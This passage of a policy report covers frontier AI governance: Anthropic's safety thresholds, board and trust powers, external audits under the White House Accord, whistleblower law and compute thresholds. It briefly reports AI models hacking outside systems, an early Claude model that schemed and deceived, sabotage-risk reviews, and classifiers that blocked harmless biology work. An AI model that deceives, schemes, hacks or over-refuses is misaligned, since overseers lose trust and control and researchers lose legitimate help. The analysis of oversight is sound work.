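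Sixteen hours is two working days, so by the graders' estimate the model made the work about seven times faster. But CB-2 is not about speed. A team with millions of dollars can pay for a literature review that takes 15 days. It lacks a specialist's sense of which plan will work, and the low feasibility scores suggest that Mythos 5.2 could not supply it. On this evidence, Anthropic's decision looks right.

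Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but wanted to know what score would have changed it. Anthropic seems to gather a lot of data and then make an overall judgement, and Mowshowitz doubted that this would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand. Each model is a little better than the last, so each looks safe by comparison. Setting a pass mark in advance would make the decision easier to check, although a fixed pass mark on a bad test could be worse than good judgement.

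In its review of the Mythos 5.1 evidence, MCNAIR pointed out that Anthropic depends on tests that need a lot of human labour. The newest automated CB-2 test its reviewers knew of was from May. Human trials are probably the best evidence available, but they are slow, and Anthropic published three of these system cards in ten weeks.

Anthropic had also changed the threshold itself. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier wording concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. In May 2026, Anthropic replaced it with the requirement that a model could substitute for a world-leading specialist, and called the change a clarification. Anthropic believed that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged it to be below the new threshold. That judgment would have been much harder to defend under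 the old wording.

If a model crosses CB-2, Anthropic plans to extend its CB-1 protections to more kinds of use and advise policymakers on the most worrying threats. It had already put expanded biological safeguards on Opus 5.5, so crossing the threshold would have changed less than one might expect. The recommendation for the whole industry is much more demanding and would probably require security good enough to resist well-resourced attackers, but Anthropic does not promise to meet it alone.

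Strict safeguards can also hinder legitimate scientists. In August, Anthropic changed Fable 5's classifiers so that they blocked about 85% fewer biology conversations, because they had been stopping too much harmless work (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). The model still refused help with fields such as virology and toxicology. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but biomedical researchers must apply for Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Staff who run such a programme decide which laboratories to trust with access.

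The more serious dispute about Mythos 5.2 concerned automated research. Anthropic's threshold is a rough doubling of the pace of AI progress, plausibly because of automation. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached it. Mowshowitz objected, citing METR's estimate that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly 3 times. Faster research may not speed up progress by the same amount, so the estimate does not prove Anthropic wrong. But this is the threshold that can make outside review compulsory, and Anthropic's managers decide whether the company has crossed it.

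### Who can overrule management?

Ordinarily, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust see an Anthropic risk report only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. The Trust's main power is over the board. Anthropic's October 26, 2026 filing to go public confirmed that the Trust elects a majority of the directors and that its trustees may not directly hold company stock, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). A majority of directors could replace the chief executive, but that is a slow and drastic way to stop one release.

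A single share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else that shareholders decide. The seven co-founders, including chief executive Dario Amodei, hold that share through their own company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing this vote. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

Public investors will therefore be unable to force the company to release a model sooner, which is useful if they care mainly about profit, but they also won't be able to make it more careful. The Trust's power has no end date but can be amended, so the Trust's independence depends partly on who must agree to an amendment.

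Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The foundation's safety committee can order the company to hold back a model, a more direct power than Anthropic's Trust has in ordinary cases. But when the structure took effect, nearly the same people sat on the foundation's board and the company's board.

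Formal powers can also fail. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. A board that wants to stop a popular and profitable release needs enough support among employees for its decision to hold, and clear evidence from governance staff would help it win that support.

### How many people do this?

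Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of governance staff at AI companies. McAleese's 2025 survey, which relied partly on guesswork, put all of Anthropic's safety staff in its technical table. That must come from how the survey sorts organisations, since Anthropic's policy requires at least one governance post.

Olson's transatlantic-flight estimate is no more precise. Olson also calls investment in safety roles a rounding error next to the money spent on making models more powerful. That may be true, but a headcount would not prove it, because both kinds of work spend much of their money on computing power.

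Anthropic's figure of at least 200 employees refers to those who receive unredacted risk reports. Its policy does not set a minimum number of people to apply the policy. A few dozen governance staff at each of the largest developers seems plausible given how many tests and documents each release needs, but this is a guess. A useful count would separate people who can delay a release from those who write about it afterwards, and make clear whether engineers who build safeguards are included.

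### Should careful people work there?

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to the risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026) reported that David Robinson had left OpenAI by early October, calling its culture "broken". Robinson had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, one of the main governance jobs. On October 8, Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026).

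OpenAI replied to Robinson that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. It did delay training runs after the Hugging Face break-in, which supports the second claim, although the delays came after the harm. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for the risk of extinction within a decade, but considered current models low-risk. Hubinger and Coxon seem to agree that the danger is serious. Their dispute is largely about whether working at Anthropic reduces it.

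The case for leaving is that a frontier developer's main business is building more powerful models, and safety staff may make that easier by reassuring customers, regulators and new recruits. Their pay, shares and friendships also depend on the company, which gives them reasons to go along with decisions they dislike. Someone who leaves can speak more freely to legislators and journalists, and a well-known resignation may achieve more than another year of writing internal memos.

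People who stay can take part in decisions that outsiders learn about months later. Governance staff see test results before release and may be the first to notice that the company has changed a threshold or that a safeguard has failed. Anthropic lets staff report breaches anonymously and promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. An employee can therefore stay and object, and still be able to leave and speak out later.

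If a careful analyst leaves, the company will fill the vacancy, so the value of staying depends on how much more the analyst would notice than the replacement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the analyst has an 85% chance of noticing a dangerous result and the likely replacement has an 80% chance. Staying then adds five percentage points to the chance that the result is noticed. If the replacement would catch only half of such results, staying adds 35 points. The argument for staying is strongest for people with rare skills and at companies that many careful people have already left. It fails if management ignores warnings, because noticing a problem then changes nothing.

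80,000 Hours' *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* (2024) took a middle position after a survey of experts who disagreed widely. It judged safety research, security and some governance roles much more likely to do good than jobs that simply speed up AI. But it saw a real danger that most roles at these companies hasten powerful AI before adequate safety measures exist. By that reasoning, someone who writes risk reports is more likely to do good than someone who lobbies against regulation, even if both have "policy" in their job title.

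The most useful evidence would be a record of what happened when governance staff objected. The case for staying would be strong if they had delayed or changed several releases for reasons that later proved sound, and weak if managers had overruled them each time or nobody had ever objected. Anthropic commissions a yearly outside review of whether it followed the procedures in its policy, but the review doesn't assess whether the decisions were good.

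Researchers could also test this by comparing OpenAI's safety reports before and after Robinson left, to see whether the company still published unfavourable results and gave outside testers as much time. A fall in quality would suggest careful people are hard to replace, but if quality held up, leaving would have done little harm. Researchers could also ask legislators whether the resignations changed their minds about a bill. Until someone does this work, the answer depends heavily on the particular job, and on whether the person in it can delay a release or take an objection directly to the board.

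## Who checks whether companies keep their safety promises?

Most frontier developers judge for themselves whether they have kept their safety promises. California's legislators removed yearly outside audits from SB 53 before it became law, and testing institutes examine models much more than they examine management. The EU's Code of Practice goes further by normally requiring signatories to have independent evaluators test any model with systemic risk. External auditors, which check a company's safety claims or its compliance with rules and promises, could do more, but the profession is only starting.

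### What an outsider can check

To check a model or its safeguards, an auditor needs much the same access as a testing institute. It must be able to test several versions of the model, with the safety filters on and off. It must also confirm that customers get the version it tested. The developer can still make the result out of date a week later by adding a tool or relaxing one setting.

To check whether a company followed its own release rules, an auditor needs checklists, records of decisions and interviews with staff in several departments. Some claims in company reports are harder to verify. If a company says it has disclosed all its large training runs, the auditor has to account for how the company used its chips.

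Testing only the model would have missed much of what went wrong in the 2026 break-ins. Anthropic's first three incidents began because nobody had checked the internet connections, and an auditor reviewing the test procedure could have noticed this. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call judging a whole company by one of its parts an "abstraction error". A company might protect its public product well but its model weights badly. At least two frontier developers have had research secrets stolen.

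The paper proposes four levels of audit:

| Level | Length | Main access | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Several systems in more depth, internal records, staff interviews | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
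| 3, high | Several years | All models, training data and decisions | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At levels 1 and 2, the auditor can find mistakes and sloppiness but assumes the company isn't lying. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for every frontier developer and, soon, level 2 for the leading ones. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet practical. The cost estimates are very uncertain, and several of the paper's 48 contributors work for organisations that could be paid to do the audits.

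### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.

*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that the idea came from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, who discussed it with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner. Zuckerberg then circulated a draft, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gathered support for it, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Zuckerberg was therefore the main architect of audits that his own company will undergo.

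The Accord is one page long. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the Accord's four commitments, which originally had no dates. On December 3, the White House announced dates that the companies had agreed on with its AI task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Commitment | Dates agreed in December |
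|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and stop them from hacking other systems | Roadmap by December 31, 2026; minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and problems get fixed | Team formed by December 31, 2026 |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator | Auditor hired by December 31, 2026 |
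| An independent board committee that oversees this work and receives the auditors' reports | Companies aim to hold a meeting by January 31, 2027 |

The second and fourth commitments resemble internal audit in other industries. As Schuett (2023) explains in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, internal auditors work independently of senior management and report directly to the board. A team that answered to the chief executive would be much weaker, because it would be checking its own boss's decisions.

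The Accord has no penalty for breaking a promise, and nobody has the job of enforcing it. It also sets no date by which an auditor must finish, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who had not yet started work. The promise about the board committee is even weaker, since the companies say only that they "will aim" to have it meet, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

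Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026). Rivals have a motive to expose each other's lapses, but they can't see inside each other's test environments. The task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, comes closest to an enforcer. In October it told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). The government could put pressure on a company in other ways, as it did with the export-control order on Anthropic's models, but the Accord doesn't commit it to do so.

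The administration also has political ties to the companies. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who signed the safety pact for the company, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the Accord, although Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed on the text. Both companies train their own models and rent computing power to other developers. Microsoft later signed the Paris Call, an international declaration that also includes a promise of some outside testing. No Chinese developer signed the Accord.

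The December dates are still an improvement on 2023, when companies made similar promises to the Biden White House. O'Brien and Miller reported at the time that the text did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them accountable. The Accord doesn't name auditors either, but on January 1 anyone can ask each of the six companies which auditor it has hired. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The Accord mentions that laws might eventually follow.

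### Who could do the audits?

METR has the most relevant record. Besides its work on the Hugging Face attack and Claude Opus 5.5, it has reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of its models sabotaging the company's work. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first level 1 audits.

Apollo Research, based in London, specialises in testing whether models deceive the people who use or oversee them. In 2025 it advised Anthropic against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4, which schemed and deceived too readily, according to Anthropic's system card. Anthropic changed the model before releasing it. This is a rare public example of an outside evaluator recommending against a release.

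McAleese's 2025 count implies that METR and Apollo together had about 50 full-time equivalent staff. The AI Verification and Research Institute (AVERI) is a nonprofit founded by OpenAI's former policy chief, Miles Brundage. According to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, it promotes audits and helps set standards for them but doesn't carry them out. AVERI is probably tiny, judging by the January 2026 paper, on which Brundage and four co-authors listed it as their affiliation.

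The large accounting firms Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC each employ hundreds of thousands of people and know how to handle confidential records, but none of them seems to have published an audit of a frontier developer's protection against catastrophic risk. Smaller firms have checked companies' procedures. In January 2025, for example, the accounting and certification firm Schellman certified that Anthropic's system for managing AI met the international standard ISO 42001. Such a certificate doesn't show that a particular model is safe. A joint team could combine an accounting firm's staff with METR's or Apollo's knowledge of models.

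At the Institute for Progress's figure of $350,000 a year per employee, the $1 million cost of a level 2 audit would pay for about three people for a year. Auditing all six signatories at that level would therefore occupy roughly 17 people, a third of METR's and Apollo's combined staff in 2025. Level 3 audits, at $4 million each, would need nearly 70, more than the two organisations had. These figures are probably too high, because some of the money would go on computing, but most of the specialists also have other research to do.

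Outside evaluators make mistakes too, as Irregular did, and several developers could hire the same one by December 31.

### Have companies kept earlier promises?

The most thorough study is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It covers eight commitments that 16 companies made to the Biden White House between July 2023 and July 2024, including testing their models for dangerous capabilities and protecting their weights. The team split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, keeping the original wording, and searched the companies' public documents up to the end of 2024 for evidence of each. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6%). The whole team discussed the rest.

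On average, companies had public evidence for about 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta scored 67%, Nvidia 50% and Apple 13%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government.

Scores were worst on protecting model weights, where 11 companies got zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only 17% can be right, because only five companies scored above zero and none met more than two of the three indicators, so the average could not be higher than 20.8%.

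Microsoft and Amazon, which are outside the 2026 Accord, averaged 70%, and the five Accord signatories in the study averaged 71%. The results therefore don't suggest that companies outside the Accord are less open than those inside it. xAI had made no promise, so it had no score.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge serious limits to this kind of scoring. A zero means they found no public evidence, but the company might have kept its promise without saying so. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and publishing full details of how a company protects its weights could help someone steal them. High scores can also mislead. The average for watermarking was 92%, partly because companies that made no images or audio automatically got full marks.

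Vague promises are especially easy to keep. OpenAI got the point for advancing AI safety research, but in May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had never delivered the 20% of its computing power it had publicly promised to its team working on controlling superhuman AI. That promise was separate from the White House commitments, so the score isn't wrong, but a point can be weak evidence of how much a company supports safety research. The study also can't show whether the promises changed what companies did.

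Researchers can fill some gaps in the evidence by asking companies directly. The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute at New York University, studied the promises that technology companies made in 2024 to limit deceptive AI content in elections. Before publishing, it emailed the signatories to ask for statements on their progress. It judged that Adobe had met four of its eight commitments, partly met three and failed to meet one. This method is fairer to companies that publish little, but they may describe their own work flatteringly, and their replies are no substitute for an audit.

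The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies on what experts think is necessary, whether or not the companies promised it. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of experts graded eight developers using public documents and companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or lower. No company got better than a D for its plans to control AI that surpasses humans. The grades depend heavily on the panel's views, and the institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, so a company can dismiss a bad grade as advocacy. The same three companies lead in both the index and the White House study. Both may partly measure which companies publish most, since neither was done with the access an auditor would have.

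### Who pays the auditor, chooses it and reads the report?

An auditor with full access can still be too lenient. Under the Accord, each company hires its own auditor, and an auditor that wants its contract renewed has a reason to avoid reporting bad news. METR says it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. It still depends on developers' goodwill, because they can decline to invite it back.

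A company's power to choose its auditor may matter as much as the money it pays them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's safeguards are inadequate and any competent auditor has an 80% chance of rejecting them. If an outside body assigns one auditor, the safeguards have a 20% chance of passing. If the company can privately consult three auditors and hire the most favourable, the chance that at least one approves is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. With five auditors it rises to 67%, even if all of them are honest. Requiring companies to disclose every auditor they approach would expose this practice, and having an outside body assign the auditor would prevent it. Anthropic has taken a partial step by letting its Long-Term Benefit Trust approve the outside reviewers of its risk reports.

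The public will rarely see a full audit report, for the good reason that it might describe unfixed security flaws. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the board, executives and sometimes regulators, and publishing a summary. None of the Accord's four commitments requires even a summary. Brundage and colleagues also recommend that if a company withholds something from an auditor without good reason, the auditor assume the worst, as financial auditors sometimes do.

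Financial auditing has dealt with these conflicts for longer. The American energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding huge debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $52 million from Enron the year before, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. It also made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor and created a public board to inspect audit firms and punish bad ones. The Accord's board committee will receive the auditor's reports, but the text doesn't give it the power to hire the auditor.

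Brundage and colleagues attribute failures like Enron to auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. This explanation fits the Houston office of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, better than the whole firm, which took in about $9 billion a year. A specialist AI auditor would depend far more on each client, because there are only about five frontier developers. If all of them paid it equal fees, each would provide about a fifth of its income.

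Reform didn't end accounting scandals. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after €1.9 billion turned out to be missing, although EY had approved its accounts for years. Financial auditors at least have detailed rules on what correct accounts look like. There is no agreed standard for how much risk from an AI model is acceptable, so an AI auditor can more easily check whether a company followed its own framework than whether the framework was any good.

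A draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would have had CAISI license and oversee "independent verification organisations" that audit models. Every frontier developer would have needed a licensed auditor but could have ignored its recommendations, Transformer reported. The revised FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act also rely on independent organisations to test models.

A licence would help keep out incompetent auditors, and the threat of losing it would give the rest a reason to be strict. Licensing would not settle who chooses or pays the auditors. The licensing body would also need enough experts to judge the auditors' work, and CAISI has had trouble hiring enough to test models. Supporters of private auditing argue that companies can recruit specialists faster than governments, and that dividing the work stops any one institution from controlling all oversight of AI. But government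 evaluators, whom the SAFE AI Act would use instead, don't have to compete for clients.

### Whistleblowers

Employees often know about a problem long before an auditor could find it. On the day of the Accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu. The story about OpenAI's missing computing power, which no public document would have revealed, also came from insiders.

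Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company and told them they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. It dropped the practice after journalists exposed it.

California's SB 53 has protected some whistleblowers since January 2026. A frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the report is true. Employees who win a retaliation lawsuit can recover their legal fees. Large developers must also send monthly updates to anyone who uses their anonymous reporting channel, and tell directors about the reports every quarter.

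The protection has large gaps. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who found a hidden test result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of illegal conduct. Staff at an outside contractor such as Irregular are probably not covered either. The protection also doesn't extend to people who go to the press.

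European law is broader. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors as well as employees, and in some circumstances people who go public. The AI Office has accepted anonymous reports since November 2025. But most frontier developers do their main work in the United States, where the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, apparently has not passed.

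Auditors could make whistleblowing easier. Brundage and colleagues recommend protected channels for staff to reach auditors, and rewards for exposing secret computing facilities or theft. In a routine interview, an employee might tell an auditor something they wouldn't tell a journalist. SB 53 does not include outside auditors among the people to whom staff can safely report a danger, so California would need to add them before anyone could rely on such interviews.

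## What do think tanks and advocacy groups contribute?

Think tanks and advocacy groups try to influence the people who can pass a law or hold back a model. They do research, draft laws, train officials and put public pressure on politicians. A few donors pay for much of this work. Critics see that as undue influence, while the donors say they are paying for expertise that governments have been slow to build.

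### From research papers to campaigns

Some of the research is about policy years ahead. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines national rules and international institutions for frontier AI, partly modelled on those for nuclear weapons. It suggests making access to the newest AI chips conditional on taking part.

Other research answers practical questions that officials already have. IFP estimated what a fully staffed CAISI would cost and listed places where the administration could find money if Congress refused, including a Commerce Department fund for one-time expenses. It also calculated that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending on AISI as a share of the national budget. That comparison is useful for persuading legislators but is a poor guide to what CAISI needs, because the cost of testing a model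 doesn't depend on the size of a country's budget.

Several groups draft rules. In 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law. While preparing it, the group argued that no existing law or proposal required a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. Think tanks also respond to government consultations, as GovAI has done in the United States since at least 2022.

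Lawyers check whether a rule would survive in court. In *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) studied how a statute or agency could define the most advanced models. American judges no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of an unclear statute, so an agency that wants to update a definition as the technology changes needs clear permission from Congress.

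Much of the daily work consists of briefings. In September 2026, the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board listed a job for a policy adviser in London who would write reports and briefings for senior audiences, advise political leaders, and run projects on AI assurance and open-source frontier models.

GovAI does research and trains people. In November, GovAI (2026) announced that it had opened a permanent office in Washington and hoped to expand its US policy research team from five people to dozens in the coming years. It runs a part-time course for people who work in Congress, the executive branch and think tanks. Three groups have finished the course, and a fourth will finish in December. Since autumn 2025, 30 people have also completed its three-month Washington fellowships.

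GovAI's recent American research covers job losses, the economics of data centres, obstacles to military use of AI, and whether AI could enable catastrophic cyberattacks on the power grid. Only the last is clearly about catastrophic risk. A think tank probably has to help officials with the problems they already worry about if it wants them to listen.

Advocacy groups try to change what voters and politicians care about. The Future of Life Institute grades companies in its AI Safety Index, and in March 2023 it published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Legislators now attend campaign events. A photograph in FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026) shows Representative Don Beyer, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, speaking at that year's Pro-Human Assembly.

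### Why researchers chose training computation

The compute threshold is probably the clearest case of an idea that moved from this research into law. A legislator who wants to regulate only the most dangerous models needs a way to identify them before anyone knows what they can do. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, written at GovAI, Heim and Koessler (2024) explain why training computation seemed the best available measure.

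A developer can easily estimate how much computation training will take before it starts. More computation has generally produced more capable models, so a company that cuts computation to avoid a rule will usually get a weaker model. Computation costs money, so a high threshold exempts small companies. CSET, the Georgetown think tank, also sees this as an advantage.

Outsiders can check the figure too, because large training runs need scarce chips, and whoever sells or rents out those chips has records. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, at its full speed of 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. Reaching 10²⁶ operations in three months would therefore take about 40,000 of these chips, and more in practice because chips rarely run at full speed. Newer chips are faster, but a developer still needs thousands of them.

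These advantages also had a drawback. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that because computation was measurable and tied to physical supply chains, policymakers came to define the frontier by what goes into a model instead of what it does in real use.

### The arithmetic

For a standard language model, training takes roughly

6 × parameters × training tokens

operations. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens therefore needs

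6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

| Rule | Threshold | The example model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | More than 10²⁶ | 4% below | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | 9.6 times the threshold | In force |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶, including fine-tuning | 4% below before fine-tuning | In force |

About 5% more training data would take the model past 10²⁶ operations. Whether it crosses that threshold also depends on which operations count. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pretraining, the main training run, because later stages such as fine-tuning were small and developers repeat them many times. SB 53 also counts fine-tuning, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

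The later stages have since grown. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, report industry estimates that these stages use 10% to 20% of all training computation. At 10%, the example model's total would be about 1.07 × 10²⁶, so California would treat it as a frontier model, although it would not count as one under the method Heim and Koessler recommended.

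### How the threshold became law

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies that used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model to notify the government, report how they protected the model's weights, and share the results of red teaming. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU set its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American one. Heim and Koessler found that the computation used for the largest models was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, it would grow from the EU threshold to the American one in only about 20 months.

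California's legislators adopted the American threshold of 10²⁶ in SB 1047, which would also have let a new state body change it starting in 2027. SB 53 kept 10²⁶ but replaced SB 1047's minimum training cost with a minimum developer revenue. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection first set that minimum at $100 million to spare startups. According to the committee's later analysis, amendments to address opponents' concerns raised it to $500 million and excluded models below the compute threshold. The amendments also removed the attorney general's power to adjust definitions, so changing the compute threshold now takes a new law.

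Researchers had proposed compute thresholds by 2023, and GovAI says it produced some of the earliest work on governing computing power. Research may therefore have shaped the rules, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did. Heim and Koessler published their defence of thresholds in May 2024, after the executive order, so they were defending a choice governments had already made.

### What the threshold misses

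Better algorithms let developers build an equally capable model with less computation, so a fixed compute threshold misses some dangerous models. Cheaper chips also push a larger number of harmless ones above it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who called such thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". According to Caputo (2025), regulators could once predict roughly what a model would do from the resources used in pretraining, but there was increasing evidence that pretraining no longer drove progress in the same way.

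Companies can also use computation when a model is answering people. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, reasons before it answers and does better on many tasks when given more time. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding, although SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a more extreme illustration, in which heavy computation during use cuts the training needed for a capability from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁴. The EU and American thresholds don't count computation during use.

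A third way around the threshold is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's output. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model writes 10 trillion tokens of training text for a model with 20 billion parameters. By the same formula, training the small model takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. The EU's method also counts the computation used to generate training text, at about two operations per parameter per token, which adds 8 × 10²⁴. The total of 9.2 × 10²⁴ is just under the EU's threshold and less than a tenth of California's. The small model may have some of the larger one's dangerous capabilities, even though it won't match it at everything.

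This matters even when the developer is already covered. Anthropic or OpenAI would still be a large frontier developer under California law after releasing a distilled model, but it would have to publish a risk summary for the new release only if the model was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

Defenders accept much of this criticism. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to use thresholds as a first filter to choose which models to examine, then use evaluations to decide which safeguards each model needs. Even a crude filter can save officials from examining thousands of harmless models. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that the most powerful models will probably keep exceeding today's thresholds. They think the bigger problem will be that regulators waste scarce expertise on ordinary models that also exceed them.

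### Rules for companies, and other replacements

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead of the model. A law might apply to any developer that spends more than a set amount on AI research each year, which they think would cover five to ten American firms at most. Financial regulators already work this way, because banks change their products faster than officials can write rules for each one. Regulating companies would also let officials address risks that don't belong to any single model, such as stolen research secrets or careless testing. The break-ins of 2026 support this argument, since many of the faults were in the companies' test procedures.

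SB 53 partly takes this approach with its revenue test, but revenue is a poor measure of what a laboratory can build. A startup that spent $2 billion a year on research and sold nothing would be exempt from the law's main duties, though a test based on research spending would cover it. Neither test would cover a small team that made a downloadable model more dangerous.

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI by performance, as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. This definition is closer to what people worry about, but someone has to test a model to know whether the rule applies. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) argues for counting computation during use. A regulator would then have to allow for a figure that differs from one user to the next and is unknown before release.

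Another proposal is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body whose rules would legally bind every frontier developer. A company could appeal to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. Lawfare reports that the executive branch is considering one. The proposal's main critics expect the industry to capture the organisation.

For now, the best replacement is probably a combination of compute thresholds to flag very large training runs in advance, a spending test to cover the companies behind them, and evaluations to determine what each model needs. Only evaluations would reliably catch a dangerous small model, so the weakness of compute thresholds makes testing institutes more important.

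### Dependence on a few donors

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until 2025, is the largest donor in this field. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has given away $7 billion, much of it to global health and animal welfare, and is on track to give $2 billion in 2026, according to *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). Its AI governance grants typically range from $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Request for Proposals*. A small think tank that relies on such a grant has to ask for renewal soon after the grant starts, which gives it a reason not to annoy the donor.

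Some donations are much larger. In November 2025, Coefficient gave $36 million to Redwood Research, one of the two outside groups that OpenAI later brought in to analyse the attack on Hugging Face. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that such work would clearly not exist without philanthropy. Berger argues that donors can act before governments are ready, and that companies shouldn't regulate themselves.

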